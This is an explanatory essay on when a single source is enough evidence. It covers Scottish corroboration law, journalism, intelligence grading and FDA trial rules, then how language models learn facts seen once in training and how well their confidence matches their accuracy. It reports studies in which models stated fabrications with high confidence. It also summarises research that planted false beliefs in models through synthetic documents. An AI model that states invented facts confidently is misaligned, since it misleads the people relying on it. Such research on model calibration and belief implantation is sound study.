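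The High Court of Justiciary went further in *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* (2024). It held that a recent statement can provide corroboration even without distress, and can corroborate the attacker's identity as well as the crime. Scottish Legal News reported an eight-to-one majority in *Solicitors concerned at ruling on corroboration* (2024). Several judges reasoned that the person who heard the statement is a separate source.

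Lady Paton, who dissented on identity, imagined a petrol station employee who runs outside after an armed robbery and shouts to a customer that he recognised the robber as a local man, Peter Smith. He is honestly mistaken. The customer can confirm that the employee was distressed and that he named Smith, but only the employee saw the robber's face. Lady Paton concluded that there is "one single source" for the robber's identity.

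The customer's evidence still has some value, because it shows that the employee didn't settle on Smith's name later. Suppose that, on the employee's word alone, there is an 80% chance that he is right, a 10% chance that he mistook someone else for Smith, and a 10% chance that he made up the identification afterwards. The customer's evidence rules out the last possibility, so the chance that the employee is right rises to 80/90, or about 89%. Evidence from more customers who heard the same shout wouldn't raise it further. Lady Paton was worried about mistaken identity, and she counted the sources correctly for that purpose.

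In September 2026 the High Court of Justiciary returned to the subject in *His Majesty's Advocate against PK*. The question was whether evidence equally consistent with innocence, such as a laboratory finding that intercourse took place, can corroborate an allegation of rape. That finding is powerful evidence against a man who denies intercourse, but it adds nothing if he says the woman consented, because it is then just as likely on his account as on hers. After the case, Roddy Dunlop, the head of Scotland's advocates, warned in *The death of corroboration* that Scotland had effectively abolished the requirement.

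### Newsrooms and intelligence services

A newsroom's two-source rule is about when to publish. It protects against a lone source who is lying or misinformed, and usually only delays the story. It fails if editors count reports without asking where they came from, as NPR did with the rumours of Gabrielle Giffords's death. The Associated Press's test is instead whether someone with reason to know has confirmed the claim, so one surgeon could satisfy it where ten officials who had heard the same rumour would not.

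Intelligence services often grade their evidence instead of setting a minimum number of sources. *From Unreliable Sources*, a critique of these methods, describes the Admiralty Code, which grades each source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for unknown, and the information from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for unknown. These grades concern belief, though other people then act on them. In NATO's version, analysts can give a 1 only if they are certain the information comes from a different source than the information they already have.

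The grades have several weaknesses. The code has no rule for combining the letter with the number, so it is unclear whether a B3 report deserves more trust than a C2. Analysts reportedly give most reports a B2, which sounds positive without sounding overconfident. An enemy can also build up a source's record with true but trivial information, then use the source to pass on one important lie.

The case of Curveball, the defector behind almost 100 reports on Iraqi weapons, shows how badly relying on a single source can go wrong. Curveball, whose real name was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, gave German intelligence a detailed account of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Nobody found any such laboratories after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in 2011 he admitted that he had invented the story.

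A simple two-source rule might not have helped. When the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, described the laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003, he cited four sources. Curveball was the most important, and US defence intelligence had already warned that one of the others was a fabricator. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that if the agencies had traced the reports about Iraq's weapons to their origins, they would probably have found political organisations in the West rather than events in Iraq.

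The paper also suggests that analysts believed Curveball partly because he gave so much detail, and argues that detail should make a lone source less believable because a detailed story is less likely to be true beforehand. But this overlooks the lesson of Laplace's lottery, that a liar is also unlikely to invent exactly those details, so the two effects can cancel. The value of detail as evidence depends on whether honest informants tend to give more of it than liars do, and a defector seeking asylum has a strong motive to supply plenty. The paper is more convincing when it says that a second, independent witness to the same details would have been almost conclusive. No such witness came forward, and as with the politician's death, that absence was evidence against his story, though weaker, because governments try to hide secret weapons.

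### One drug trial or two

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long wanted two rigorous studies before it approved a new drug. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one would be the default, as The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports. The two-study requirement, too, is a rule about action, since it determines whether a company may sell the drug. It guards against lucky results and faults peculiar to one trial. A second trial with new patients provides a second independent source, unlike a second article about the first trial.

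Suppose that one in ten of the drugs tested works. A trial gives a positive result for 90% of the drugs that work and for 2.5% of those that don't. One positive trial raises the chance that a drug works from 10% to 80%, and two raise it to 99%. If half of the drugs tested work, one positive trial raises the chance to 97%. A stricter statistical test could also guard against luck in a single trial, but it wouldn't expose a fault in how the researchers ran the trial.

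The FDA expects companies to provide confirmatory evidence along with the one trial. BioSpace's *It's Official* says this can include data on how the drug works, findings from related diseases or results in animals. Like the blood on the clothes in Hume's example, this is a different kind of support from a second eyewitness, and its value depends on how often it would also turn up for a drug that doesn't work. The change is less abrupt than it sounds, because in 1997 Congress allowed approval on one study plus confirmatory evidence, and BioPharma Dive notes that many drugs in recent years have reached the market with only one pivotal trial.

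### Should one source ever be enough?

A fixed rule requiring a second source is simple and hard to argue around. Convincing liars are dangerous because they make their own case seem exceptional, so a rule with exceptions for very convincing witnesses offers little protection against them. A fixed rule also forces a liar to find an accomplice, who might make a mistake or confess. This advantage disappears if one person can easily produce several reports, for example by publishing ten web pages in an afternoon, and the rule counts each page as a separate source.

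The main drawback of requiring a second source is that it excludes good evidence. Such a rule would reject a single report with a likelihood ratio of 90,000 but accept two independent rumours with a ratio of 3 each, for a combined ratio of only 9. It would exclude the date of birth given by the museum, despite a credence of 95%, along with much of what anyone knows about obscure people. In criminal law, it most harms victims of crimes committed in private, which seldom have a second eyewitness.

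This drawback helps explain why Scottish judges kept widening what could count as corroboration. Lord Carloway, then Scotland's most senior judge, wrote in the 2024 ruling that the main protection against wrongful convictions is the need for proof beyond reasonable doubt, not a count of sources. Lady Paton replied that countries without a corroboration rule have other safeguards that Scotland lacked, such as unanimous juries. If she is right, a court that loosens the rule should add another safeguard.

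A two-source rule works best when a true claim would soon produce a second independent report and acting on a false one would do serious harm. The politician's death meets both conditions. An editor loses little by waiting a few hours, and if no other report appears, that is some evidence that the claim is false. The painter's birthday doesn't meet the first condition, because a second source may never appear even if the date is correct.

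## Facts that appear only once in training data

Suppose a museum's web page is the only document in a language model's training data that gives a painter's date of birth. If a user asks for the date without providing that page, the model can rely only on what its weights retain from the page, so it may give the wrong date even if the museum had the right one.

### Faulty memories and mistaken sources

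A date that a model gives from memory can be wrong because the model misremembers the source page or because the page itself was wrong. If there is a 70% chance that the model is recalling the page correctly, and a 95% chance that the page's date is right, the model should be about 67% confident in the date (0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665). This assumes that the model remembers right and wrong dates equally well. It also ignores the chance that a misremembered date is right by luck, which is tiny when there are thousands of possible dates.

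If the page is in the prompt, the model only has to copy the date, so the credence returns to nearly 95%. Looking up the page again therefore adds about 28 percentage points, even though it provides no new evidence about the painter.

Copies of the page in the training data also improve recall. Forty copies might raise the chance of correct recall to 99% and the credence to 94%, but no number of copies could raise the credence above 95%, because they all repeat the museum's date. Forty independent records would justify much more trust, but the model usually can't distinguish, from its weights, whether it learned from copies or independent records.

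Asking a model the same question several times can expose a faulty memory. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Three identical answers would have been some evidence that the model remembered a source, but no evidence that the source was right.

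### Estimating what the data left out

A model will also face questions about people who never appeared in its training data. A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates how common such questions will be by counting the people who appeared exactly once.

Suppose ten documents, drawn at random from a large collection, each give one painter's birthday. One painter appears in four of them, another in three, and three more in one each. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next document will be about a new painter is the share of documents whose painter appears only once, which is 3/10.

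This works because the documents came in random order, so any of the ten could have been the last to arrive. Exactly three of them are about a painter who doesn't appear in the other nine. On average, the share of these singletons equals the chance that the last document was about someone new.

The chance that the next document is about a new painter is slightly lower than the expected share of singletons, because the painter must be absent from one more document. If a painter accounts for a share p of the whole collection, and the sample has N documents, that painter adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the expected share of singletons and p(1 − p)^N to the chance that the next document is about someone new. Summed over all painters, the two totals differ by at most 1/N.

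An estimate from ten documents can easily be far off. With a million documents, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the truth with 99% probability, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use.

### Why a calibrated model makes mistakes

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) to explain some of the plausible falsehoods, or *hallucinations*, that language models produce. Their result concerns *arbitrary* facts, which no rule can predict, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't cover *systematic* facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

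They assume that the training documents are independent random samples, that each contains at most one such fact, and that all these facts are true. They also assume that statements missing from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, the following holds for a model trained on n documents:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

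Here, a model is calibrated if, taking together all the statements it produces with a given probability, their total probability matches how often they occur in real text. Under these assumptions, a model that only repeated its training documents would never state a falsehood, but it would be miscalibrated because it would give no probability to the new facts that keep appearing in real text.

The bound's third term is negligible for posts about lunch, because far more false ones are possible than true ones. If half of the posts about lunch in the training data occur only once, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of those it generates. But each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so for birthdays the term is 300/364, or 82%, which makes the bound almost useless.

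Kalai and colleagues proved a better bound for such cases, which also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". In their version, each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of equally likely options, and there is only one way to write it. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability:

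error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. For birthdays, it compares how often the model gives answers that it rates as more than 1/364 likely with how often those answers occur in the training distribution. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Use the model to classify birthday claims, by labelling a claim true if the model gives it a probability above 1/364 and false otherwise. Test this classifier on a mixture of half true claims and half random false ones.
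2. For a person whose birthday was not in the training data, the model has no information that favours the right date. It makes no difference if one imagines chance picking that date after training has finished. The classifier is therefore wrong about half the time on claims about such people.
3. If the classifier labels a false claim true, the model gives that claim a probability above 1/364, so it will sometimes state it. If the classifier labels many true claims false, real text often contains claims that the model considers unlikely. A calibrated model has to produce unlikely claims just as often, and nearly all of those it produces will be false.
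4. Adding up these errors shows that the model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, apart from the correction terms. Twice one half is one, so the model gets nearly all its answers about unseen people wrong. The singleton rate estimates how often such answers come up.

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and there are 100 million training examples. The corrections for the number of wrong answers and for sample size are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model must err at least about 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible. With a million examples, the correction for sample size would be nearly 12 points.

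The bound applies to a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to be a useful assistant. Text-prediction training tends to produce a small δ. If a model gave its high-probability answers too much or too little probability overall, scaling them all up or down would improve its predictions, and training rewards such improvements. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" more often than its training text does, which reduces errors but worsens this kind of calibration. It can also have the opposite effect if developers' tests reward guessing.

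*Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions that people draw from Kalai and Vempala's work: that a calibrated model must make some errors, and that its error rate is close to the share of facts it has not seen. Both require the correction terms to be small. In a version of the bound with weaker assumptions, one correction grows with the size of the training data until the bound no longer rules anything out.

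### Two misreadings of the bound

Kalai and colleagues summarise their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts. The nearly optimal model in their proof memorises every birthday in its training data, including those that appear once, and is wrong only about people whose birthdays it never saw. The result therefore does not imply that a model gets the facts that appear once wrong, or that each of those facts has a 20% chance of being false.

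The singleton rate therefore estimates how much is missing from the data. The bound applies to the error rate over a whole class of questions and doesn't give a probability for the painter's date. A real model may also forget some singletons, which would add to its errors. The word "facts" in the summary is imprecise, because the theorem's rate is a share of training examples. In the sample of ten documents, three of the five painters appear once, so the singleton rate is 30% (three of ten documents) rather than 60% (three of five painters).

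The theorem assumes that all the training data are true, including the museum's claim, so it can't show whether a date from one page deserves less trust than a date from forty. It is therefore also a misreading to treat the bound as a reason to distrust facts that come from a single source.

Mistakes in the data would raise the error rate further. Suppose 20% of questions are about people the model never read about, and 5% of the birthdays in its training data are wrong. Even a model with a perfect memory would then get about 24% of the questions wrong: nearly all of the 20%, plus 5% of the remaining 80%.

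### Experiments with singleton rates

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They began with simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the previous one. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, which gave an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 of its own.

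As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have ended near 100%, but these models became less calibrated as singletons became more common, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

Miao and Kearns then gave extra weight to some of the training records without changing the singleton rate. In some tests with 5,000 training records, counting 312 of them (about 6%) twice halved the share of false records. When they counted every record twice, the improvement disappeared, because the relative frequencies were the same as before.

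The researchers also trained four small T5 and GPT-2 transformer models on invented biographies. In one test with T5-Small, 27.65% of the biographies appeared only once in the training data. For the last third of training, the researchers repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times. The model's hallucination rate when writing biographies freely fell by roughly 40%, but its calibration got worse. Its error rate when asked for particular facts fell slightly and then levelled off. Without the repetition, that error rate would have kept falling slowly, but the hallucination rate would have stayed higher.

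The best time to repeat items depended on the type of model. Repetition late in training helped both T5 models but increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, which improved by 8–10% when the repetition came early. Repeating items both early and late had little or no effect on any of the four.

Miao and Kearns think repetition works by concentrating a model's output on facts it has learned well. That helps when the model can choose whom to write about, but someone who asks about an obscure painter has already chosen the subject. The error rate on particular facts matters more to that person, and it hardly changed. The researchers suggest that repeating the singletons themselves might work better, but they didn't test this. It could strengthen the model's memory of the museum's date whether or not the date is right.

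### How many times a model needs to see a fact

The 70% chance of correct recall in the painter example was an assumption, and the real figure depends on the model and on how often the fact appears. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes tests that added invented facts to the training data of models with 360 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The rise was roughly logarithmic, so each extra exposure added less than the one before.

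A model can still learn a rare fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model at regular intervals during training. The model learned some facts that appeared between one and ten times, and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times. Whether the model can recall the painter's date may therefore depend partly on luck, including what it learned after training on the page.

The wording of the repetitions also affects how well a model learns a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that saw the same statement repeatedly often gave approximately correct answers but had trouble using the fact precisely in new kinds of questions. Models that saw varied examples of the fact did better. Forty rewritten versions of the museum's page could therefore help a model use the fact better than forty exact copies would, even though both sets rest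 on the same single source.

Frequency can also affect which of two competing answers a model prefers. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested this by training models further on 50 pairs of invented people, varying only the relative frequency of certain associations. In all nine runs, the models' preferences shifted towards the more frequent association, though the average effect was about ten times larger in a Ministral model than in a Llama model. If one page gives the painter's correct birthday and ten others copy a mistake, a model may well learn the mistake.

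### Does training favour reliable sources?

A model could partly make up for this by learning more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. How strongly it remembered a claim would then be some evidence of whether the source was right. But *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of models' media literacy, points out that training text usually comes without labels showing its origin, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Some researchers have trained small models on documents labelled with their web domains, but these experiments are still early.

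In one controlled setting, a model learned to favour a reliable source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave a model statements that matched made-up aliases to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters. Separate questions and answers in the training data always agreed with the statements that began with one string and always contradicted those with the other.

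The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, this time without any questions and answers that could confirm them. In tests, it made more use of statements marked with the reliable string than of those marked with the unreliable one. The difference was small, but it was larger in bigger models and when the strings indicated accuracy more consistently. On one test, however, the model did even better with statements marked by a string it had never seen, a result the researchers couldn't explain. The model may have learned to discount statements with the unreliable string more than to rely on those with the reliable one.

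Later experiments with more realistic documents found little sign of such discrimination. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on tens of thousands of generated documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Some versions attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, some to fictional ones, and some to nobody in particular. The models believed the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

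Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This reduced belief in absurd claims, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were false. The models could evidently judge the documents but did not do so while learning from them.

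Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found a similar failure in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. After training on these documents, the model identified the story as fictional in 22% of its answers, whether or not strongly worded warnings surrounded each document. Across all the tests with warnings, the figure was about 9%.

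Penman's remedy is a separate module that alters the weight changes during training, so that the model learns both what a document claims and that the claim is fictional. The model then identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, even though the documents no longer carried warnings. But a person still has to decide which documents to treat as fiction, so the module wouldn't help a developer who doesn't know whether the museum's page is right.

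These findings don't necessarily conflict. The random strings had a perfect record that the model could learn from, whereas the names in Slocum and colleagues' documents may have had no such record in the model's training. The false claims also appeared in thousands of documents that agreed with one another, and models typically came to believe them only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A source's apparent credibility might matter more for a claim that a model reads only once. None of these experiments tested that case, so they are not evidence that a model remembers the painter's date better because it came from a museum.

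## How well models' confidence matches their accuracy on rare facts

Models recall rare facts less reliably than common ones, so a calibrated model would also be less sure of them. To test whether real models are calibrated on rare facts, researchers have to measure accuracy, confidence and rarity on the same questions, and only accuracy is fairly easy to measure.

### Measuring confidence

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. This can make an answer look more certain than it is. Suppose a model is asked for a birthplace and gives "Los" a probability of 30%. It then gives "Angeles" a probability of 99% once it has written "Los". The whole answer has a probability of about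 30% (0.3 × 0.99), but the average is nearly 65%.

Even the probability of the whole answer may not match the model's confidence in it. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a model that is 70% confident in an answer will be right most often if it always gives that answer, so it should produce the answer with 100% probability. Token probabilities are also often unavailable because the leading models typically provide only text, as Mason and Anand (2026) note in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*.

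Researchers can ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that these percentages partly reflect which numbers are most common in the training text. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), models answering scientific questions mostly stated one of a few high scores, which did not correlate with whether their answers were right.

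A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models how likely their own answers were to be correct, then asked again in different words. The stated probability changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers.

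A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the model gives the same answer. This avoids the problem with averaging tokens, but a model can repeat a mistake consistently. Consistent answers can also lack what Skyrms calls resilience, meaning that they change easily when the model is given new information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8%.

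*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is one of two statistics that summarise how well any of these measures works. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) notes that the result depends on how many groups the researchers choose.

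The other statistic, *AUC* (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC depends only on how the confidences rank, so a model that gave all its right answers 20% confidence and all its wrong ones 10% would have a perfect AUC but be badly calibrated.

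### Measuring rarity

The most direct way to measure rarity is to count how often something appears in the training data, but few developers publish their data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counts names in Dolma, the open text collection used to train the OLMo models. It also applies these counts to Llama and Qwen models, although the overlap between their training data and Dolma is unknown. Name counts can also overstate how often a particular fact appears, because a collection might mention a painter 500 times but give the painter's date of birth only once.

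Other researchers use Wikipedia to estimate how rare a fact is. Page views measure how much people read about a subject, which can differ from how much has been written about it. A television series about a painter could multiply views of the painter's page without adding anything to a model's training data. Ni and colleagues count the Wikipedia pages in different languages that are linked to a person or place, and the Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer.

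That last count comes closer to measuring the fact itself, but a document that mentions a basketball player and a city may be about a game there rather than the player's birth. The count also leaves out the rest of the web. None of these measures distinguishes forty copies of one record from forty independent records.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition of rare knowledge. They argue that language, culture, specialist subject matter and time, as well as low frequency, affect what models fail to learn.

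### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models were more likely to answer a question correctly when more training documents were relevant to it. Mallen and colleagues found the same year that models were more accurate on questions about more popular subjects. Neither result shows whether models' confidence changes to match their accuracy.

Ni and colleagues measured models' confidence and accuracy on three sets of questions: who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and where a basketball player was born (13,309). The films are the best known, followed by the songs and then the players. They tested six models, all old by current standards. The table gives accuracy first, then average confidence based on token probabilities.

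| Model | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% / 99% | 72% / 95% | 35% / 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% / 90% | 36% / 79% | 13% / 60% |
| Qwen2 7B | 40% / 82% | 26% / 78% | 10% / 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% / 75% | 12% / 79% | 4% / 79% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47% / 88% | 25% / 87% | 7% / 82% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44% / 88% | 19% / 84% | 8% / 80% |
| Average of the six | 53% / 87% | 31% / 84% | 13% / 76% |

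Average accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for birthplaces than for films, but average confidence was only 11 points lower. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 34 points for films and 63 points for birthplaces.

Of the three sets, the birthplaces are most like the painter's date of birth. The median number of Wikipedia documents mentioning both the player and the right city was one for the birthplaces GPT-3.5 got wrong and three for those it got right. But even a birthplace with only one such document was not necessarily a singleton, because sports websites also publish players' birthplaces.

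The three sets differ in more than rarity. Every model did worse on the song questions than on the film questions, even though the song questions had more linking documents. Among the questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly, the median was 17 documents for songs and 9 for films. Among those it got wrong, the medians were 7 and 5. Part of the growing gap may therefore come from the kind of question.

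The wrong answers help explain why confidence stayed high. When GPT-3.5 got a birthplace wrong, it tended to name a better-known city than the right one, and it often named the same cities. This is a sensible way to guess, because someone who knows nothing about a player has the best chance of being right if they name the city where the most players were born. But their confidence should match that city's share of players, which might be only a few per cent.

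Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from averaging token probabilities. On the birthplaces that models got wrong, this method gave an average confidence of 74%, but only 34% of further sampled answers agreed with the original. Given an accuracy of 13%, average agreement across all the birthplace questions must have been between 29% and 42%. By this measure the models were still overconfident, but by 16 to 29 points rather than 63.

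Newer models have also been overconfident about unfamiliar subjects. *MSQA* (2026) tests models on questions specific to particular cultures. Most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%. Of the models named, GPT-5.2 had the lowest calibration error, at 34 percentage points, compared with 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68 for Qwen3-Next. An average gap of 34 points between confidence and accuracy is large, though the paper calls GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable. *MSQA* doesn't group questions by how often their answers appear in training data, so this is only indirect evidence about rarity.

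*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) groups results by the popularity of the option a model chose in a multiple-choice test. Average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% in all three groups, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. The 3% doesn't generalize to other questions, because it depends on how often the test's designers made a popular option the right one. More generally, the models were no less confident when an option's popularity had probably misled them. When the right choice was "none of the above", they picked it only 11% of the time and picked the most popular name 34% of the time.

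None of these studies isolates facts that a model saw exactly once. Miao and Kearns controlled how often facts appeared in their experiments with small models, but they measured calibration across everything a model generated, not its confidence in each answer to a question. The closest evidence, the basketball result, suggests that confidence falls as facts become rarer, but not nearly enough to match the drop in accuracy.

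### Can a model say when it is wrong?

Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about models' stated confidence. Mason and Anand tested four small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Their main test had 100 factual questions and 100 unanswerable ones, on topics such as invented people, fictional diseases and future events. A model could get an unanswerable question right only by declining to answer.

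When the researchers asked "How confident are you in this answer?", the models were moderately confident in correct facts and most confident in plausible fabrications, such as details of a made-up syndrome. The AUC was between 0.28 and 0.36, depending on the model, which means a randomly chosen wrong answer would usually have higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen right one. Ignoring the models' stated confidence would therefore have been better than trusting it.

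Token probabilities predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence did. Mason and Anand measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when most of the probability is on one. Entropy predicted errors with an AUC of 0.757. But it failed on citations, because the models produced invented references more fluently than real ones, which made low entropy a sign of fabrication.

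Mason and Anand also prove that a model can't always be honest if it has only the question to go on. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should answer if the study exists and decline if it doesn't, but it sees the same question either way, so it can't reliably do both. It can still be calibrated. If half the studies people ask about in this way are real, it could say there is a 50% chance that the study exists.

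In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested two more capable models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 ordinary trivia questions, but dropped one question because its answer was disputed. Each model gave its answer and its confidence together. The AUC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, so both models were usually less confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek's calibration error was only about 3 percentage points, and Sonnet's was about 5.

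The researchers also asked each question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the original. That count was much less informative, with an AUC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. All three new answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is weak evidence that they are right. DeepSeek was right on 90 questions and wrong on 9, and its three answers matched on 4 of the 9 it got wrong. Even if they matched on every question it got right, the likelihood ratio for agreement would be 9/4, or 2.25, so three matching answers would raise confidence from 91% to at most about 96%. Agreement among three independent sources with the same accuracy would have raised it much further. Repeated answers from one model add less because they all depend on the same weights.

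With so few errors, these figures could easily change in a larger test. Mistakes in the answer key can also distort them. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error and found that four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's were correct. The answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, for example, when he won eight. Without these corrections, the models would have looked more overconfident than they were.

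The two studies used different models and different questions. Small models may be worse than larger ones at judging their own answers. Wrong answers to trivia questions also differ from invented answers about people who never existed. An invented answer can be fully consistent with a question's false premise, whereas a model that recalls a real fact incorrectly may also retain some trace of the right answer.

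The studies also treat refusals differently. Mason and Anand's main test counts declining an unanswerable question as correct, but a model that has just declined could reasonably report low confidence. If the same rule applied to the confidence scores, it would lower the AUC, but it wouldn't explain why confidence was higher for fabrications than for correct facts.

The timing of the confidence question probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Meyer and colleagues also asked for confidence after the model had answered, as Mason and Anand did, and the AUC was still 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Sonnet. A better comparison would give the same models both sets of questions and ask about confidence in the same way.

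Neither study tested questions about rare facts, which fall between these two kinds. A question about the painter's date of birth has a right answer, as a trivia question does, but if a model has not retained the museum's page, the question is much like one about an invented painter. High confidence on common trivia is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence in the painter's date would be justified.

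### How often leading models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests current models on difficult factual questions in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. The models can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's *hallucination rate* as:

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct varied widely among leading models. It was 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. At maximum effort, it was 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

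These figures measure how willing a model is to guess, not how well calibrated it is. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models are each 95% confident in their answers to the same 700 questions and 30% confident in their answers to another 300. One model answers everything. It gets 245 questions wrong and declines none, so its hallucination rate is 100%. The other answers only when it is more than 50% confident. It gets 35 wrong and declines 300, so its rate is 35/335, or about 10%.

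A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are correct. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Fable was wrong on about 12% of all questions. Those wrong answers were about 57% of the questions it failed to answer correctly (12 out of 21), a hallucination rate almost as high as Astra's. But about 87% of the answers it gave were correct (79 out of 91).

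Models have improved greatly on this kind of test. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The current version is harder because the company has removed questions that had become too easy. But the improvement reflects both greater knowledge and changes in when models answer. Measuring calibration would also require recording a model's confidence in each answer, including those it withheld.

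### What a calibrated believer would show

The six models' average confidence about the basketball players' birthplaces was 76% when measured by token probabilities and between 29% and 42% when measured by agreement. A calibrated model that got 13% of the birthplaces right would be 13% confident on average. On the culturally specific questions, only 20–50% of the answers that most of the models gave with over 90% confidence were right, compared with more than 90% for a calibrated model.

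A calibrated believer's AUC also can't be below 0.5. Its 90% claims are true more often than its 60% claims, so its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Its AUC would be exactly 0.5 if it had the same credence in every answer. The small models in Mason and Anand's study scored well below 0.5, so they were not just uninformed about their own errors but tended to be more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek and Sonnet came much closer to the ideal on ordinary trivia.

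Someone who knew how overconfident a model was could correct for it. Ni and colleagues trained a small program to convert token-based confidence into a better estimate of accuracy. On the kind of question it was trained on, the program reduced the average calibration error from 0.51 to 0.03. On other kinds, such as questions about birthplaces after training on films, the error was 0.14. A correction that works for common facts may be too small for rare ones.

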